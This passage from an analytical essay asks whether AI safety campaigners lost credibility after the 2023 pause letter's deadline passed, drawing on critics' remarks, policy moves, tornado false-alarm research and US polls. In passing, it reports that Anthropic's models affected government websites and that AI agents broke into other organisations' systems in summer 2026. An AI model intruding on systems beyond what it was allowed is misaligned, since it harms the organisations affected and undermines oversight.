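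Some on the left had doubts too. *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (Hauser, 2026) argues that people who truly believed in a catastrophic risk would give up some of their other policy preferences to prevent it. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that the technology critic Paris Marx has called the apocalyptic scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that promotes AI companies' products. Wennerberg accepts that the researchers are sincere but blames the way they talk for people not taking them more seriously. Wennerberg's examples are an Anthropic employee who mentioned human extinction as if it were a fun fact and another researcher who buried a 20 per cent chance of disaster within a year under dry qualifications.

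Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 per cent or more, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. This is strong evidence that companies did not invent the fear. It also suggests that the missed pause had not discredited the fear among experts, although believing in a risk is different from trusting the groups that campaign about it. The survey has no bearing on Hauser's complaint, which is about what advocates are willing to give up.

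The best-supported charge of bad faith was against a company, Anthropic. Amodei attended the White House meeting in late September 2026 without disclosing incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials about them on 8 October and published an account the next evening. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes one official as saying, "They were hiding the ball." Anthropic replied that it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete.

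Curi also found lawmakers of both parties tired of executives who alternated between promising prosperity and warning of doom. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". These politicians were criticising companies, and it is unclear how far their irritation extends to campaigners with no product to sell.

| Critic | When | What they blamed | Kind of credibility |
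|---|---|---|---|
| Reid Hoffman | September 2023 | Tone | Influence with developers, and candour |
| Sriram Krishnan | August 2025 and after | Forecasts of imminent AGI | Accuracy |
| Internet Governance Project | June 2026 | The 2023 letter, read as a failed forecast | Accuracy |
| Anonymous senior Democrat | September 2026 | Extreme predictions | Accuracy |
| Crozier | September 2026 | Funding | Candour |
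| Trump administration official | October 2026 | Late disclosure of incidents | Candour |
| Hauser | November 2026 | Unwillingness to compromise | Candour |

None of these critics blamed a missed demand.

### What officials did after the dates

Most officials did more about the advocates' concerns after September 2023, which suggests that the missed pause did not reduce the advocates' influence. In the week the six months ended, Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, was in Washington promoting the coming summit as a way to "create an institutional framework" for AI safety. Biden's executive order, the summit declaration and the European Parliament's approval of the AI Act all followed within six months. No official is known to have stopped meeting the letter's organisers, though nobody seems to have published a count of such meetings.

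The clearest reversal came in January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The pause letter's date had passed sixteen months earlier, and the change of president explains the reversal better than the letter does.

In August 2025, after GPT-5 came out, Transformer predicted that policymakers would come to believe that AI progress was slowing and see less urgency in preparing for powerful AI. California's legislature was then considering SB 53, a bill on the safety of frontier models. A technology trade group was urging Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose it, and OpenAI had suggested that the state treat the company as already compliant because it had signed a European code of practice. Newsom still signed the bill at the end of September, less than two months after GPT-5's release. In December Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's equivalent, the RAISE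 Act, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

Transformer's prediction fits the federal government better. In December 2025 Trump issued an order to weaken state rules on AI. The following month Sacks told an audience at Davos that a "fit of pessimism" and 1,200 different state laws could make America lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). But the administration had published its plan to remove AI regulations in July 2025, before GPT-5's disappointing launch, so the launch gave officials an argument for a policy they had already chosen.

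In June 2026 the same administration, which had spent its first year removing rules, took a step towards oversight. Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified test for identifying the most powerful models. Developers could then give the government confidential access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The scheme is voluntary and much weaker than what the pause letter's signatories wanted. Officials had considered a 90-day review and even a system like the one for approving medicines. By October a federal task force was working on a process for reporting AI incidents.

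After Coxon's warning, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill requiring developers to build a human-operated "kill switch" into AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, a proposal that combines the main demands of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 and 2025 letters. But House Republican leaders showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent, and many Democrats were already talking about it as work for 2027.

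Company leaders changed their tone twice. In January 2025 Sam Altman was confident about AGI, but by August he was saying the term was not useful (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*). In September 2026 he and Amodei were warning loudly about the dangers of advanced AI. Neither change happened near the end of the six-month pause.

Opposition hardened in the same month. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", according to Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026). The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials dismissed the warnings as cyclical panic about data centres. "Cyclical" suggests that they had heard such warnings before, and it was the closest they came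 to accusing advocates of raising false alarms. Mostly, they attacked the advocates' politics, which they would have had little reason to do if the advocates had no influence.

### Whether the dates caused any of it

The main opponents of a pause had reasons that did not depend on a date. Forlini writes that the administration fears losing ground to China and worries that a slowdown in AI could bring down the stock market. Hoffman had a company to build. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups have been spreading attacks on people who warn about AI, though he concedes that well-funded groups are also promoting the warnings. These opponents would probably have opposed a pause in 2026 even if nobody had asked for one in 2023.

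Evidence that a missed date damaged the advocates' credibility would have to come from someone who had taken them seriously, then dismissed them after the date passed and gave it as a reason. Krishnan comes closest, but his complaint was about a forecast, and he had rejected its conclusion months earlier. The lack of a clear case is only modest evidence that the dates did no harm, because officials rarely say publicly why they have stopped engaging with someone.

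The advocates' gains in 2026 are just as hard to interpret. AI agents broke into other organisations' systems that summer, models became far more capable, and employees of the leading companies began to say in public what campaigners had been saying for years. Each could have influenced a lawmaker who had never heard of the pause letter. These events may also have masked a loss of trust in the advocates, since an official who thinks little of PauseAI can still be alarmed by a resignation at Anthropic.

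A fairer test would compare how the same officials deal with the same group before and after a deadline. The red-lines campaign may allow such a test in 2027. Its organisers have been holding workshops with government representatives, so it should be possible to find out how many of those representatives still attend after the deadline.

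## Did advocates lose credibility with the public?

American polls give little sign that people worried less about AI because a date had passed. In one series, concern about human extinction fell in the year or so after the pause letter's six months ended, but most of that drop had reversed by June 2025. There is much less polling evidence about trust in campaigners, because pollsters have mostly asked about AI itself, companies and politicians.

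### What research on warnings would predict

Weather forecasters have long feared that people who hear too many false alarms will stop responding. Researchers call this the false-alarm or cry-wolf effect. Tornado warnings are a good place to look for it because about three in four U.S. warnings are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used casualty records from 1986 to 2004 to compare parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). After adjusting for other factors, they estimated that a tornado would kill 12 to 29 per cent more people and injure 14 to 32 per cent more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. These effects are large, but they counted casualties and did not observe how people responded to warnings.

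In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of a tornado warning what they had done. A county's actual false-alarm rate predicted whether residents had protected themselves, but not how common they thought false alarms were. Respondents also disagreed widely about what a false alarm is, and officials don't tell the public when a warning proves false. People may react to experiences they can't sum up as a rate, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way.

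Other researchers have found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people would take protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to act. Trainor and colleagues also note that much of the earlier research, including work on hurricanes and floods, found no cry-wolf effect.

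A laboratory experiment comes closest to isolating the cause. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had participants read a series of forecasts and decide each time whether to salt a town's roads. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the full design. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Most participants also received advice from a computer, and LeClerc varied how readily it recommended salting. The analysis covered 354 psychology students, who each saw 60 forecasts.

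| Computer recommends salt if the chance of freezing is at least | Recommendations | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Average trust, from 1 to 6 | Influence of the advice (1.00 = none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students trusted the advice less when it produced more false alarms, but by less than half a point on a six-point scale. Cutting false alarms from 64 to 60 per cent made no significant difference to trust or behaviour. With the fewest false alarms, the advice had no influence, probably because the computer had failed to warn of most freezing nights.

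Given the costs, the best policy was to salt the roads whenever the chance of freezing was 20 per cent or more, and a computer that followed this policy raised a false alarm almost two times in three. When a disaster would be much worse than the precaution against it, good warnings will often turn out to be false. An advocate who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe could reasonably ask for precautions while expecting no catastrophe.

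Showing students the probability of freezing alongside the advice was the most effective change. It raised average trust from 2.49 to 2.74 and led to better decisions. In the debate over whether AI safety advocates had cried wolf, one reader had argued that overconfidence puts off only technical people. LeClerc's students were not weather experts, yet seeing the probability increased their trust. A road-salting game is very different from politics, but the result gives some support to advocates who state their uncertainty.

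### Where the comparison fails

When the pause letter's six months ended in September 2023, nobody had learned whether systems more powerful than GPT-4 were too dangerous to build, so the public could not yet judge whether the letter's warning was right, as it soon can with a tornado warning.

Suppose an engineer asks a town to close a bridge for six months, and the town refuses. If the bridge is still standing six months later, the engineer has not raised a false alarm, because the request was for time to inspect it. The townspeople have mainly learned that the engineer has little influence. If the bridge stands for another 20 years, they can fairly conclude that it was safer than the engineer thought, but the six-month date is no more relevant to that conclusion than any other.

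A family that spends an hour in the basement for nothing has a reason to resent the next warning, but the pause letter asked companies to stop work and asked almost nothing of the public. The students in LeClerc's study also received dozens of forecasts in a single session, whereas most people have heard few dated demands about AI, if any.

Dated forecasts are more like storm warnings than dated demands are, but the best-known forecasts were for 2027, so in December 2026 the public could not yet judge whether they were false alarms.

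The research therefore gives no strong reason to expect a missed demand to damage public trust. If one did, the most likely sign would be a modest drop after September 2023 in concern about AI, or in trust in the people who warn about it. The disappointment over GPT-5 in August 2025 might have caused a similar drop.

### Concern about AI since 2023

The Pew Research Center asks Americans how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023. It was 51 per cent in 2024, 50 per cent in 2025 and 52 per cent in June 2026. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that Pew surveyed 3,488 adults on the dates of the 2026 poll.

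Pew's annual figures could miss a short dip in concern about AI, but they make a large and lasting fall after either September 2023 or August 2025 unlikely. They can't rule out a decline in trust in the warnings, since concern might otherwise have risen as AI became much more capable. But the figures would look much the same if most people formed their views of AI without paying attention to campaigners.

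Pew's question is also so broad that someone worried about cheating in schools would count as concerned. The polling company YouGov has asked more directly about the advocates' bleakest warnings. On 3 April 2023, five days after the pause letter made the news, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. On 20 November, two months after the letter's six-month deadline, YouGov (2023) put the same question to 1,989 adults, and the share was 43 per cent.

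A three-point fall is about what sampling error could produce. The April respondents had also just answered a question that described the letter and its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have made them more anxious. YouGov checked for this kind of problem later that month by asking a modified version of the extinction question, and reports that the result was much the same.

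The larger drop came afterwards. In a YouGov poll of 1,110 adults from 27 November to 3 December 2024, only 36 per cent were concerned about extinction, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing news site. The share was 37 per cent in March 2025. YouGov (2025) reports that by the end of June it was back to 43 per cent, the same as in November 2023.

| Share of American adults who | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
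|---|---|---|---|---|
| are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% (June) |
| are concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (November–December) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | – |
| expect AI's effects on society to be negative (YouGov) | – | 34% (December) | 40% (March), 41% (April), 47% (June), 45% (August) | 46% (March–April) |

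The drop in 2024 is the best polling evidence for a cry-wolf effect. People had heard in spring 2023 that AI might kill everyone, and more than a year later, when that hadn't happened, they were somewhat less worried. But the missed date itself probably didn't cause the drop, most of which came more than two months later. Fading news coverage may also have contributed, since extinction had been in the news in early 2023 and people tend to worry less about a danger once they stop hearing about it. The missed date is even less likely to explain the rebound, because nothing had happened by June 2025 to make the pause letter look more successful.

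In the 2024 poll, 36 per cent of all respondents were concerned about extinction, compared with 49 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. The latter were presumably the most likely to remember the letter and know that no pause had followed. Their greater concern fits poorly with the idea that informed people felt misled, but it does not show that the letter kept its credibility with them, because they may have read about AI because they were already worried.

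The extinction figures stop before GPT-5 came out, so a different YouGov question is a better guide to what happened next. It asks whether "the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society" will be positive or negative. YouGov (2025) interviewed 1,122 adult citizens from 8 to 11 August 2025, starting the day after the launch, and found that 45 per cent expected negative effects. That was two points lower than in June, within the margin of error of about four points. Many respondents would not yet have heard that GPT-5 was a disappointment. That news had had months to spread by the time YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 citizens the same question, between 31 March and 2 April 2026, and the share was 46 per cent.

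Some of the growing concern about AI has little to do with the dangers that most safety campaigners emphasise. The share of adults who told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI would reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. General measures of concern could therefore keep rising because people fear for their jobs, even if an advocate lost all credibility on extinction.

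### Speed, pauses and regulation

The public supported the idea of a six-month pause when the letter came out. In its poll of 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for such a pause and asked whether they would support a pause "on some kinds of AI development". Sixty-nine per cent said yes and 13 per cent said no.

That figure depended partly on the wording. AI Impacts, a research project that compiles surveys on AI, also lists a YouGov poll in which 56 per cent supported a six-month pause. Rethink Priorities, a research group that AI Impacts warns may have an agenda, found 51 per cent support for a pause on AI research after respondents had read arguments on both sides. In a poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more caution about AI, 49 per cent supported a "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research and 25 per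 cent opposed it. This was the lowest support of the four polls, even though a campaigner's poll can exaggerate support by asking a leading question. The words "legally enforced" probably lowered support by reminding people that somebody would have to make companies stop.

In 2026 two large pollsters asked about the speed of AI development instead. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of the 5,119 adults Pew surveyed from 17 to 23 February thought AI was advancing too quickly, while 2 per cent thought it was advancing too slowly. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly,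 including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

The September interviews took place during OpenAI's eleven-day pause and within weeks of Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone, but Pew had found almost the same share in February, before that summer's incidents. This suggests that the September figure did not just reflect a temporary scare. The one-point difference between the surveys is not meaningful because the questions differed (Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16 per cent chose it). Both surveys came after the six months had ended and GPT-5 had come out, so they cannot show whether either event changed opinion. In both, most Americans agreed with the complaint behind the letter three years after its request had failed.

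Support for regulation is a somewhat tougher test of opinion than the belief that AI is moving too fast, because it means wanting the government to act, though not necessarily in a particular way. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 75 per cent wanted AI to be more regulated and 4 per cent wanted it less regulated. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a lower figure of 66 per cent, up six points from December 2025. Navigator is a progressive polling project, so its choice of questions deserves some caution, although 61 per cent of the Republicans it surveyed also wanted more regulation.

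### Trust in the people giving the warnings

A person can fear AI and still think its best-known critics are cranks or self-promoters, so a poll showing that many Americans worry about AI doesn't show that they trust those critics. Measuring credibility directly would require asking the same people whether they trust a particular group, both before and after the date in its demand.

The available poll questions are about institutions other than advocacy groups. Gottfried and colleagues report that in Pew's February 2026 survey, 67 per cent of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. About six in ten lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Labow reports that 31 per cent approved of President Trump's handling of AI. Asked which party would handle it better, 23 per cent chose the Democrats,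 21 per cent chose the Republicans, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

This distrust could help campaigners, who have spent three years saying that companies and governments are not managing AI safely. It could equally extend to anyone with strong opinions about AI. Partisanship also affects the answers. By 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal presumably caused more by Trump's return to office than by anything that happened in AI. Partisanship might also affect answers about trust in the Future of Life Institute if respondents associated the institute with one party.

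Navigator's October 2026 poll comes closest to addressing the question. It found that people most trusted independent experts from outside government and the AI industry to regulate AI. That is encouraging for scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, who have publicly supported the campaigns. But respondents could have been thinking of experts who consider the warnings overblown, and trusting experts to write rules is different from trusting an organisation that stages protests or collects signatures.

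A missed deadline can damage advocates' credibility only among people who knew about it. YouGov's April 2023 question described the letter before asking for an opinion, so the answers do not show how many respondents already knew about it, or how many knew in September that its six months were ending. Research on tornado warnings suggests that few did. In surveys by Lim and colleagues, people's estimates of how often local warnings were false bore no relation to the actual figures, even though tornadoes could destroy their homes. The public is unlikely to have kept better track of an open letter to technology companies. Even fewer people have probably heard of the red-lines campaign's deadline at the end of 2026, which its organisers have directed mainly at diplomats.

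Officials and journalists are more likely than the public to remember such dates, so the public could still hear about a missed one from a columnist or politician who keeps bringing it up. Critics such as David Sacks and the Internet Governance Project have tried to use past warnings to discredit the advocates, but the figures for public concern barely changed in the months after Sacks's post.

### The 2026 midterms

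In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of the US Congress by wide margins. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favour stronger safety rules did well. Voters had evidently not come to see support for AI safety as disqualifying.

The result proves very little about dates. Transformer also concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A group can look successful because it backed candidates who would have won anyway, particularly in a year when one party does so well. AI was not an obvious advantage for the Democrats either, since the two parties were almost level on the issue in the AP-NORC poll six weeks earlier.

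The candidates who did talk about AI mostly raised issues other than a pause. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. A voter could have supported a candidate for any of those reasons without knowing that anyone had asked for a six-month pause.
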